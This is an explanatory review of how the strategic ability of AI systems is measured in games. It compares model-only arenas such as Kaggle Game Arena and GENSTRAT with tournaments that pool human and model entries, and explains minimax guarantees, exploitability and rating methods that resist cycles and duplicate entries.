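# Human versus model opponents in evaluations of AI strategic capability

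## The question and the terms it needs

Evaluations of strategic capability in artificial intelligence (AI) measure how well a system does when the result depends on other players' choices as well as its own, as in chess, poker, haggling over a price, or defending a computer network against an intruder. Testers usually have the system play many games and count the results. In most current tests the opponents are other AI systems, because a model is available at any hour and costs far less than a skilled person. But a skilled person may study a system for days, find what it does badly and build a plan around that, and a model opponent may not do the same. How far results against models carry over to people is therefore a separate question.

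Unlike a sprinter's time over 100 metres, a win rate depends on the opponents as well as the player, so judging a player's skill from wins requires knowing who the opponents were. Someone who wins 80% of games at a school chess club and 20% at a national championship may have played equally well at both.

*Strategic competence* is skill at reaching a goal when the outcome also depends on what others choose to do. A negotiator uses it to judge which offer the other side will accept. The *opponent pool* is the set of players against whom someone earns a score or rating, such as the members of the school club. *Model-versus-model evaluation* scores AI systems by their results against other AI systems, for example by ranking ten models by the chips they win from one another at poker. In *self-play*, a system trains or is tested against copies or earlier versions of itself. The program AlphaZero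 learned chess, Go and shogi this way. An *adaptive opponent* studies the other player and changes strategy to beat that player. For example, a poker player might notice that a rival folds to most large bets and start making large bets with weak cards.

### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

In a game of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores one point, a loss minus one and a draw zero. One player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average, this player breaks even against a copy of itself, because two identical strategies cannot both be ahead. It also breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, since every move then wins, draws and loses equally often.

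Suppose an opponent notices the excess of rock and always plays paper. The player loses an average of 0.5 points a round by playing rock half the time, ties when playing paper a quarter of the time, and wins back 0.25 by playing scissors in the remaining quarter. Overall, the player loses an average of 0.25 points a round.

| Opponent's play | Rock-heavy player's average points per round |
|---|---|
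| A copy of the rock-heavy player | 0 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 |
| Always paper | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the *best response* to this player, meaning the strategy that does best against a given opponent's strategy. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much a best response wins against it, beyond the game's fair value. Rock-paper-scissors favours neither side, so its fair value is zero and the rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two players who each choose every move at random a third of the time are in equilibrium, and that strategy's exploitability is zero.

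A player can be hard to exploit and still win little. Against the rock-heavy player, the equilibrium player averages zero points a round and the paper player averages 0.25, but an opponent who switched to scissors would win a full point from the paper player every round.

A player's average score depends on its opponents, however many games are played. In a pool of nine players who always choose scissors and one who always chooses paper, the rock-heavy player averages +0.2 points a round. With the proportions reversed, the average is −0.2. Playing a million rounds in either pool would only give a more precise estimate of that pool's average. The number of rounds does affect whether an opponent can detect the habit. A random player produces about 33 rocks in 100 rounds, give or take 5, and the rock-heavy player about 50, so an opponent can usually detect the habit after a hundred rounds but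 not after three.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena is a large public test in which every player is a model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs it with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions. The arena opened with chess in August 2025. In the launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google argued that models were nearing full marks on fixed sets of questions and might have seen the answers in training, whereas a game gets harder as the opponents improve. Eight models played a knockout exhibition, while a much longer all-play-all schedule decided the ranking. The following February, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles.

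The entrants are large language models, which read and produce text, so they receive every turn as text. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for each game. In chess, the model receives the current position, the moves so far and an instruction to play its strongest move, but no list of legal moves. If it names an illegal move, it has three more tries and forfeits the game if they all fail. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. The organisers convert the results into Elo ratings, where the difference between two models' ratings predicts the expected score. Only the differences are meaningful, so the organisers set the weakest model's rating to zero. Among eleven models current in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325 points and DeepSeek V3.2 came last.

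Poker comes closer to a test of adaptation. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in separate blocks of 100. Within a block, a model sees the full history of earlier hands, and the organisers reveal both players' private cards after every hand so that habits show up sooner. They deal each block twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. They also instruct every model to start from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit what the opponent does. A model can adapt to its opponent, but only within a block of 100 hands. The final ranking does not separate what a model gained by adapting from what it gained by better play in general.

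GPT-5.2, from OpenAI, finished first in the ten-model poker contest. It won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) and had a winning record against all nine opponents. Grok 4, from xAI, came third with 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high total to large margins in favourable match-ups. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player in the field, and might have placed lower in a pool without GPT-5 mini, even if it played the same way.

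Eight models play each game of Werewolf. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night, and the other six are villagers, who try to identify the werewolves and vote them out by day. Under the standard rules the villagers won too often, so the organisers used self-play to find a fairer version, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing all eight roles for 500 games under each set of rules. Their changes lowered the villagers' win rate from 73.4% to 56.7%. The organisers accept that the win rate depends on which model plays. It could also be different with eight human players, who have their own habits of bluffing and suspicion.

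*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 November 2026 the main ranking covered ten games and 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The ten games still include chess and poker but not Werewolf. The newer ones include checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes, a bargaining game over items whose value to the other side is hidden, and a team word-clue game. About every four minutes, a scheduling program looks for pairs of models whose order is still in doubt and requests more games between them, while pairs with a clear order get few. The 147,015 matches in the November data cost about $1.44 million at the models' usage prices, and poker accounted for nearly three quarters of that.

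Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. Its 63-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 59% against the runner-up. Every game counts equally towards the total, which can hide weak or missing results in individual games. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rating of all 39 models at dots and boxes, and it had not played poker by 8 October, when the poker data end.

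A model's rating can change when the pool of opponents changes. GPT-5.5 led an earlier 23-model ranking with 310.6 points. Sixteen new models then joined, and the organisers re-entered eight older ones with updated software connecting them to the games. GPT-5.5 was unchanged but fell to fifth place with 283.6 points. Plomecka and colleagues had anchored the scale to the average of the 15 unchanged entrants, so the 27-point fall does not come from a shift of the zero point. Only 2 of the 105 pairs among those 15 changed order. Rankings within a pool can thus be fairly stable while the distances between players depend on who else is present.

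### What a ranking of models leaves open about people

No people play in these rankings, and Plomecka and colleagues treat every rating as conditional on the pool of models and the set of games, so first place means only first among the entrants. At the launch in 2025, Google acknowledged that specialised chess engines would beat every leading language model. Some chess entrants have received human-equivalent ratings, such as the estimated 1686 for OpenAI's o3 in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, but that estimate came from a tournament between models.

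The organisers hope that some of the skill models show in these games will transfer to dealing with people. Kelly describes Werewolf as a test of the communication and negotiation that AI agents need for working with humans. The game plausibly calls on those skills, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how models will do with people, because the games show models persuading other models, and groups of models behave in their own ways. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that capable models quickly settled on a common target during discussion, so the final vote mostly reflected conformity rather than what each player had privately worked out. Skill at steering such a group may not carry over to a group of people who argue and hold grudges.

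Calling a model "strong" can answer any of three questions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Which model is better? Games between models bear directly on this, for the games and the pool in use.
- How does a model compare with people? An answer needs human results on the same task, or a chain of opponents that leads back to human players.
- Would it win against people trying to stop it? Here the opponents must want to win, and must have the time and access to learn the system's habits.

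Even when two models are compared, which one is stronger may depend on the game. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal overall ratings in the 23-model ranking. Opus 5 had a combined record of 54 wins, 1 draw and 13 losses against Sol at checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes and Lines of Action (a board game in which players try to join their pieces into one group). Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches.

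Comparison with people and resistance to people are easy to confuse because both involve human players. The rock-heavy player breaks even against a person who picks at random but loses steadily to one who keeps count of its moves. A test against people who have no reason to keep count would miss this weakness, as would a test against copies of the player.

An opponent can try hard to win without adapting to the other player. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, has AI coding agents set traps for one another in real software projects. One agent adds a feature and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the work without being told that there is a bug, and wins only if its corrected version passes every test, including hidden tests for the bug. Each agent prepares its traps before the tournament and uses the same ones against every opponent, so it never tailors them to a particular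 reviewer. It must also show, in a fresh session, that it can find and repair its own bug. This requirement rules out impossible tasks but limits their difficulty to the agent's own skill at finding bugs.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, repaired 98.3% of the bugs that the other entrants in that tournament planted for it. A further comparison by Minn and colleagues, within one family of models, shows how much such a figure depends on who sets the traps. Traps from the newest version beat a fixed reviewer 42.9% of the time, against 4.0% for older versions. A programmer who had read a hundred of GPT-5.5's reviews, and knew which parts of a file it tends to skim, would be a different kind of opponent from any of these models.

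A model-only ranking can also understate what a model could do to a human opponent. The model might rank low because it bluffs or bargains in ways that work on people but fail against other models.

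## What theory says about testing a player against its own kind

The mathematical case for leaving people out of these tests altogether is that, in some two-player games, a computer can calculate the most that any opponent, human or not, could win against a given strategy. These games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess, Go and two-player poker.

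### The minimax guarantee

The mathematician John von Neumann proved the central result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Let p be the first player's strategy, q the second player's, and u(p, q) the first player's average score when the two meet. A strategy may include random choices, such as bluffing with a certain hand one time in three. For any game with a finite number of moves and positions,

max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)] = v.

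Suppose the first player commits to the best strategy it can, and the second player learns it and picks the most damaging reply. The minimax theorem states that the result is the same if the second player commits first instead. This common result, v, is the fair value of the game. In a symmetric game v is zero, and in chess or poker it is zero if the players swap seats equally often.

An equilibrium strategy p\* reaches the maximum on the left, so u(p\*, q) is at least v for every q, whether the opponent is a beginner, a grandmaster or a copy of the player. An opponent who studies p\* still can't push the player's average result below v, because the calculation already assumes the opponent knows p\*. The guarantee concerns averages, so a poker player using p\* can still lose money on a night of bad cards.

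Real systems rarely play an exact equilibrium, but a weaker guarantee applies if they come close. If the exploitability of p is at most ε, then u(p, q) is at least v − ε for every q. The rock-heavy player of the previous section has an exploitability of 0.25, so no opponent can win more than 0.25 points a round from it on average. If a computation showed that a poker program's exploitability was a thousandth of a big blind per hand, we would know without testing it against professionals that they could not win more than that on average.

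Self-play can find such strategies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) notes that when two learning programs of a standard kind play each other repeatedly in a two-player zero-sum game, their strategies, averaged over the whole run, converge to an equilibrium with high probability. A system could therefore be trained and tested without human opponents and still have a guarantee about how it would perform against them. That guarantee has to come from computing a best response to the system's strategy, because an even score against a copy does not establish it.

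A strategy that keeps a player from losing may not win the most against a weak opponent. *GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a small card game in which both players know who holds the queen, and the other player has either the jack or the king. In equilibrium, that other player always bets the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed. Its opponent, Meta's much weaker Llama 3.3 70B, called with the queen every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff and would have done better never to bluff. Astra still came out ahead in this game, by 0.90 chips on average, but other models tended to beat Llama by more, so Astra's rating for the game was well below average.

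### Where the guarantee stops

Self-play gives no guarantee until it has converged, and beating the previous version is poor evidence of convergence. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, propose strategies for Colonel Blotto. In this game, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever takes more battlefields wins. In one procedure, each new strategy was a reply to the previous one. It beat that strategy but could lose to the one before it, and the sequence cycled through three strategies. Exploitability reached 1, the worst possible when a win counts one point. Replying to a mixture of all the earlier strategies lowered it to 0.22. A tester who compared each version only with the previous one would have seen improvement at every step of the first procedure.

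The size of the game is a more common obstacle. Finding an exact best response means working through the whole game, which is feasible for small card games but not for chess or Go. An equilibrium of Go exists, but nobody can compute how far a given program is from it. Testers can instead search for a strategy that beats the program. Finding one proves a weakness, as happened with the self-trained Go program KataGo. Failing to find one may only mean that the search was too short or covered the wrong strategies.

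With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. If all three toss fair coins, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the other two always choose heads, even without agreeing to, the coin-tosser is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one chip a round. This kind of difficulty arose with self-play in the seven-player board game Diplomacy.

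Testing a player against its own kind can mislead even in two-player games if the players have shared interests. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each of these is an equilibrium. A self-driving system that always keeps left will never crash into its own copy, but even a million such tests would not show what happens in a country where people keep right. The same problem arises in bargaining. Suppose two people each demand a share of a sum and are paid only if their demands don't exceed the total. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly the total is an equilibrium. A model that has learned to demand 60% does well with a partner who asks for 40%, but gets nothing with one who asks for half. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a central obstacle to extending equilibrium methods beyond two-player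 zero-sum games, because there may be many separate equilibria and no clear way to choose between them.

### Cycles, and who else is in the pool

When testers can't measure exploitability, they usually rely on results within a pool of players. This works well if skill is *transitive*, meaning that a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. Skill is *intransitive* when results form a cycle, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

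Suppose each of those results happens 70% of the time and every player meets every other equally often. With one of each player in the pool, everyone scores 50%. If three more copies of B join, A beats four of its opponents 70% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time, so it averages 62%. C wins 30% of its games against the four copies of B and 70% against A, so it averages 38%.

| Pool | A | Each B | C |
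|---|---|---|---|
| One A, one B, one C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One A, four Bs, one C | 62% | 50% | 38% |

The players have not changed, and C still beats A 70% of the time. But Elo ratings fitted to the larger pool put A about 143 points above C, which implies that A will score 69% against C instead of the true 30%. More games would not correct the error.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a general account of this problem. It expresses each result as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Any table of log-odds splits into a transitive part, in which each entry is the difference between two players' ratings, and a cyclic part, which no set of ratings can reproduce. Elo fits the table exactly only if the log-odds around every trio of players add up to zero. In the example, each step of the cycle has log-odds of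 about 0.85, so the total is about 2.5. With one copy of each player, the transitive part is zero and the whole pattern is cyclic. Adding copies of B makes the players' average results unequal, which looks like a difference in skill.

They also found a real cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another relied on its policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat an older program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to a pool of eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

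How often such cycles matter may depend on the players' skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. In their model, very weak players lose to everybody, the best players beat nearly everybody, and the variety is greatest at the skill levels in between.

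To test this, they generated about 1,000 players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, by varying how far ahead a search program looked and sometimes making it try to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The first layer holds the players used in an equilibrium of the whole pool, the second holds those used in an equilibrium of the remaining players, and so on. The layers were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends. *JiangJun* (2023) examined more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, played by people and also found the most intransitivity in the middle of the rating range.

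Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The players in their proof use their early stones to spell out identity numbers, then look up which of them is supposed to win. No one plays Go like that, so the proof doesn't show how often such cycles would appear in a tournament. The sampled games are better evidence on that question, though the sampling method requires small games and artificial players.

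If this picture is right, pool averages are most fragile for players of middling skill. Game Arena's first language models were all weaker than specialised chess engines, and so some way below the highest level of chess play. Strong systems can still be exploited, even in a game with a narrow top. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that people found exploits in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a very high level. Some games also don't have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, the layers keep growing with skill, because a player has to mix more and more ways of dividing the troops to stay unpredictable.

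Variety in the pool helps. In a learning experiment on the same games, Czarnecki and colleagues repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a group with a player that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through strategies, but almost all groups above a certain size reached the strongest one.

### Ratings that resist copies

Several rating methods aim to give the same answer however many copies of a player enter. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one called *Nash averaging*. It uses a game in which two captains each pick one player from the pool, and the two picks play a match. The captains' game is zero-sum, so it has an equilibrium, and each player's rating is its expected result, in log-odds, against the equilibrium mix of picks. In the example above, the captains pick A, B and C a third of the time each. If there are four copies of B, they divide B's third among the copies.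 In both pools, all the players get equal ratings, as they should in a pure cycle.

The method has drawbacks. A small change in the results can make the equilibrium mix jump, so a player that was tied may suddenly fall well behind. The mix can also rest on very few opponents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises this concern about the related case of scoring agents on tasks, where most of the available data may get no weight. Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed adding a few numbers that describe playing style to each Elo rating. This picked the right favourite in all three of the Go pairings, but unlike Nash averaging, it can still be manipulated by adding copies.

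Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Marris and colleagues introduced the first copy-resistant rating for any number of players and for games with partly shared interests. Their *deviation ratings* use a looser kind of equilibrium, in which an imaginary coordinator draws a combination of strategies for all the players, and nobody gains by deciding in advance to ignore the coordinator and play one fixed strategy. The method picks an arrangement in which players would lose the most by deviating. A strategy's rating is what a player would gain by switching to it, which is never more than zero. Arrangements that tie on this criterion produce the same ratings, so there is no need to choose between them.

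They tried it on results from LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks, by treating the data as a game between two models and a third player who picks the task. In data from August 2024, four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was best at something different. Elo would have ranked the four in an order that depended on how many tasks of each type the benchmark happened to include.

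*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with near-copies and with changes in who does the judging. It uses data from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A *maximal lottery* is an equilibrium mix of models, computed from the voting margins, that no single model or other mix beats on average. Computed from all the votes, it consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which did noticeably worse with voters in some languages. The paper's *robust lottery*, which maximises the result in the worst-served group, spread its weight over four models. When someone adds inferior versions of an existing model, the robust lottery keeps the same weight on every other model. This matters because companies release families of similar models, and only four companies supply the whole Game Arena field.

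Ordinary Elo may still be good enough for many purposes. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo can fail even in some games without cycles. But when Lanctot and colleagues compared ways of ranking agents from limited data, Elo was consistently reliable. Their data were synthetic scores and results from Atari video games, where agents do not play against one another, so the finding supports using Elo for contests only indirectly. The Game Arena results also suggest that Elo is good enough, since the order of the older models hardly changed when new ones joined.

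Rating methods that resist copies still cannot account for missing opponents. If a person could beat A, B and C nine times out of ten but had no games in the data, every method described here would give the three players the same ratings as before.

### GENSTRAT: new games and exact solutions

Perfect play can provide a fixed reference point for ratings without human players. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used this approach for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so its rating could serve as zero, and every other rating measured a player's distance from perfect play. GENSTRAT, by Shadarevian and colleagues, applies a similar idea to language models and adds games that no model can have seen in training.

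Its generator produces two-player zero-sum card games with betting and hidden information. Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two miniature games common in research, belong to the same family, but the generated games may also include auctions, simultaneous moves, card swaps and chances to peek at the other player's hand. Automatic checks rejected games that ran too long, favoured one seat too heavily or had other faults, leaving 2,000 of 12,351 candidates. Shadarevian and colleagues then chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

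Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine entered in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. As in Game Arena's poker, the models played every deal twice with the seats swapped. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they were playing. The tournament therefore measured planning and judgement under uncertainty, and gave the models almost no chance to adapt to an opponent.

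GPT-6 Astra came first at 0.72 chips a game above the average, followed by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.63 or 0.64. Llama 3.3 70B was last at 2.56 below. The top four models' margins of error overlap, so their order is unsettled. There was little sign of cycles. The higher-ranked model came out ahead in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. Removing Llama changed the order of only two models, which had been tied.

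Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games, 26 exactly and one almost exactly. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against these strategies. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal (95% confidence interval −0.24 to +0.28), while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. No model won by more than luck could explain, as the minimax theorem requires.

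A strategy can break even with an equilibrium player and still be exploitable, as the rock-heavy player is by paper. The even score does show that the frontier models seldom made moves that were mistakes against perfect play. A check of 66,306 decisions from the tournament gave the same result. Frontier models chose a move that lost nothing against equilibrium play 98% of the time on the easiest third of the games and 93% on the hardest third, while the weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra chose such moves 99.1% of the time overall. The figures for the hardest third cover only two games, because the others were too large to solve.

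Equilibrium play often requires randomness, and the models were bad at it. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium mixes several moves. The strongest models nearly always gave the same answer, and GPT-6 Astra varied its choice at only 9% of these decisions. They then calculated that a best-responding opponent could use these habits to gain 0.02 chips a deal against Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest.

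These gains are small, but they measure only one type of weakness, not the models' full exploitability. The calculation assumes that the model follows the equilibrium in every other move of the game, so it leaves out what an opponent could win from mistakes elsewhere. If 0.06 chips were the full exploitability, the ε version of the minimax guarantee would apply, and no person could average more than that in these games.

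A separate test measured how well models exploit others. Three of the models wrote fixed strategies as computer programs, and several models played against them. On five solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues scored the results from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02, within sampling error of perfect, when it could read the opposing program, and 0.81 when it could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.01 to 0.71. The models could fully exploit a strategy when they could read its program, but the test did not let them discover a weakness over many games, as a human opponent might.

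The ranking carried over well to three sets of games outside the original 50. The first set had ten new games from the same generator, and Shadarevian and colleagues fixed their predictions for these before any match took place. The second had ten card games without betting. The third had six games of other kinds: three more card games, a board game with hidden areas, a repeated market and a contract negotiation.

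| Games | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six games of other kinds, each on its own | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games combined | 0.95 |

General ability does not explain all of this. LMArena scores had a correlation of 0.72 with strength on the six combined games, and the GENSTRAT ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 after controlling for those scores. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because there were only ten models. The models also ranged widely in ability, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, which makes high correlations easier to get. Individual models' ranks varied more between games than the combined results suggest. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, ranked first on the board game but between sixth and eighth on the three card games.

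Equilibrium scores also depend on getting many details right. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) re-examined the raw records of its own earlier benchmark and found that the benchmark had used a wrong equilibrium as its target and counted the software's default moves as the models' choices. In GENSTRAT, the written rules for 34 of the 50 games omitted or misstated a detail, and one software error affected about 1% of matches. These faults applied equally to both seats, and reruns with corrected rules and software changed no model's rank by more than one place.

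GENSTRAT is good evidence about which of these models are stronger in two-player games, at least between tiers. It doesn't show how strong they are relative to people, because no people played. On the solved games, the frontier models already break even against the equilibrium, which is the best long-run result anyone could get. But many people might also break even on the easier ones, and two players who both break even can differ greatly in how much they win from weak opponents or lose to observant ones. On the unsolved games, where the models differ most, there is no perfect player to compare them with. Experienced poker players could finish above GPT-6 Astra or below Llama 3.3 70B on those games, and the current scores are consistent with either result.

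## Contests that put human and model strategies in one pool

A direct way to compare models with people is to enter both in the same tournament under the same rules. Repeating the tournament and changing only the entrants can also show how much the results depend on the opponents.

### Colonel Blotto: one entry and no feedback

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) pools human and model strategies in a version of Colonel Blotto, the troop-dividing game described in the previous section. Two candidates for president each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states without seeing the other's plan. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and equal numbers split it. Whoever takes more states wins the match and scores one point, and a draw gives each candidate half a point. Each entry is a list of nine whole numbers and plays one match against every other entry.

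The first tournament had 205 valid entries, all from people. The second had 207 human entries and one from each of about two dozen models. The third had 207 human entries and 207 from models. People could submit a different plan to each tournament. The organisers explained on the entry form who the opponents would be, and gave the models similar information in their instructions. They recruited volunteers through YouTube and social networks and offered signed books and a lunch as prizes. Half the entrants were 23 or younger. Human entries closed on 2 November 2025, and the models were those available around that time.

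Human entries took the top ten places in both mixed tournaments. In the balanced one, human entries won an average of 4.63 states per match and model entries 4.37. States are a poor measure of success here because a 5–4 win earns the same point as a 9–0 win. The published scores imply that human entries averaged about 238 of a possible 413 points (58%) and model entries about 175 (42%).

The difference comes from how the two groups divided their trips. An obvious plan is to split them equally, with 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth. An opponent who expects this can nearly abandon one state and make 12 trips to each of the others, which wins almost all of them. Someone who expects that reply can give up two states, and so on. Giving up more states stops helping once a player has five strong ones, because with only four the player would need a lucky win elsewhere.

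About half the human entries had exactly five strong states, which Dagaev and colleagues define as states that receive more than 11 trips. In their statistical analysis, entries with five strong states earned 34 to 44 points more than entries with only one. The plan that won the first two tournaments and came fourth in the third was 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13. It has five strong states, and its three to five trips to each of the other states beat opponents who made only one or two there.

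Models chose from a narrower set of numbers than people did. In the balanced tournament, 43% of models' state totals ended in 1, compared with 18.5% of people's, and many of the models' totals were between 10 and 12. Only 19% of model entries had five strong states. The published breakdown implies that over a quarter of model entries made no more than 11 trips to any state. A plan with 11 trips to every state leaves one trip unused and loses to anyone who makes at least 12 trips to five states.

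Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people relied on better-calibrated rules of thumb. As an account of the average entry this is convincing, but the models varied widely:

| Entries in the balanced tournament | Points out of 413 |
|---|---|
| Winning entry (human) | 357 |
| Tenth-placed entry (human) | 340 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, average of 9 entries | 294 |
| Grok 4, average of 9 | 291 |
| GPT-5, average of 10 | 277 |
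| o3, average of 8 | 268 |
| Human average | about 238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, average of 12 | 178 |
| Model average | about 175 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of 5 | 67 |

The four strongest models were well above the human average. They supplied only 36 entries, while the human top ten were the best of 207. The all-human top ten therefore shows that the best people beat the best model entries, but a typical human entrant would probably have finished below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small and older models account for much of the low model average.

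The reply format may also have hurt some models' results. A fixed template put the nine numbers before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had to choose its plan before writing out any reasoning. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, repeated attempts or feedback could change the results.

People barely changed their plans between tournaments. Plans with five strong states made up 55% of their entries in the human-only tournament and 48% in the balanced one. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that people responded to the rules of the game more than to their opponents. They may also have had little reason to change, since five strong states already beat 11 trips in every tournament. People submitted all three plans on the same form before seeing any results, so the tournaments measured how well they guessed what others would do and gave nobody a chance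 to study a model and exploit patterns in its play.

### Programs that play in place of their authors

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lets models revise their strategies after seeing results. Each model writes a program that plays for it, and in each round it has up to 30 steps to edit the program before the programs compete. It then receives detailed logs of the games. It keeps no memory between rounds except what it has written into its own files, and it normally can't see the opponent's program. Eight models from 2025 played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds across six games, including poker, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first.

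To compare models with people, Yang and colleagues built a "ladder" of human-written programs for each of two games. RobotRumble is a battle between teams of robots. In Core War, a game from 1984, two programs share a computer's memory and each tries to make the other crash. The ladders consist of 58 public programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, ranked by Elo from matches against one another. A model starts with the weakest human program as its own code and plays the others from weakest to strongest, seven rounds each. It moves up if it wins the last round and enough of the others. The paper gives two thresholds for this, a majority of rounds in the main text and three rounds in the appendix.

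The table shows the highest rung each model reached in five attempts, counting up from the weakest program, next to its Elo rating against the other models.

| Model | RobotRumble: Elo against models | RobotRumble: rung out of 58 | Core War: Elo against models | Core War: rung out of 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
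| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

No model completed either ladder, and Yang and colleagues call the gap between models and human experts substantial. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program. But GPT-5 mini got past all but one of the RobotRumble programs and all but four of the Core War ones. These results suggest that the best models of 2025 could beat most of the public human programs but lost to a few at the top.

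The four models' order on the ladder is nearly the reverse of their order in the main ranking, although Yang and colleagues call the two sets of results broadly consistent. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models but climbed higher than the other three in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led both games against other models but finished lowest of the four on the RobotRumble ladder and second lowest on the Core War ladder.

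Part of the explanation may be that the ladder rewards different skills. Most attempts ended because the model lost the last round against an opponent, not because it lost most of the rounds. A model that keeps rewriting a working program may therefore do worse than one that leaves it alone. Results from four models, each scored on its best of five attempts, are also too little evidence to establish a general pattern. Still, among these four, the model with the highest model-only rating was not the one that did best against human-written programs in either game.

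The human programs on the ladder are fixed, so only the model can adapt, and the models were not very good at it. After losing a round to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next less than a third of the time, compared with 71% overall. Some of that drop is expected, because losses are more common against strong opponents. But the logs of the models' work also contain evidence of weak adaptation. For every model outside the Claude family, more than 65% of rounds contained edits with no basis in earlier results or tests, according to a GPT-5 judge that Yang and colleagues checked against human reviewers.

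Access to the opponent's code did not reliably help either. In a separate Core War test, three models could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 looked in 13% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. A person who knew Core War well would probably have made more use of the opponent's code.

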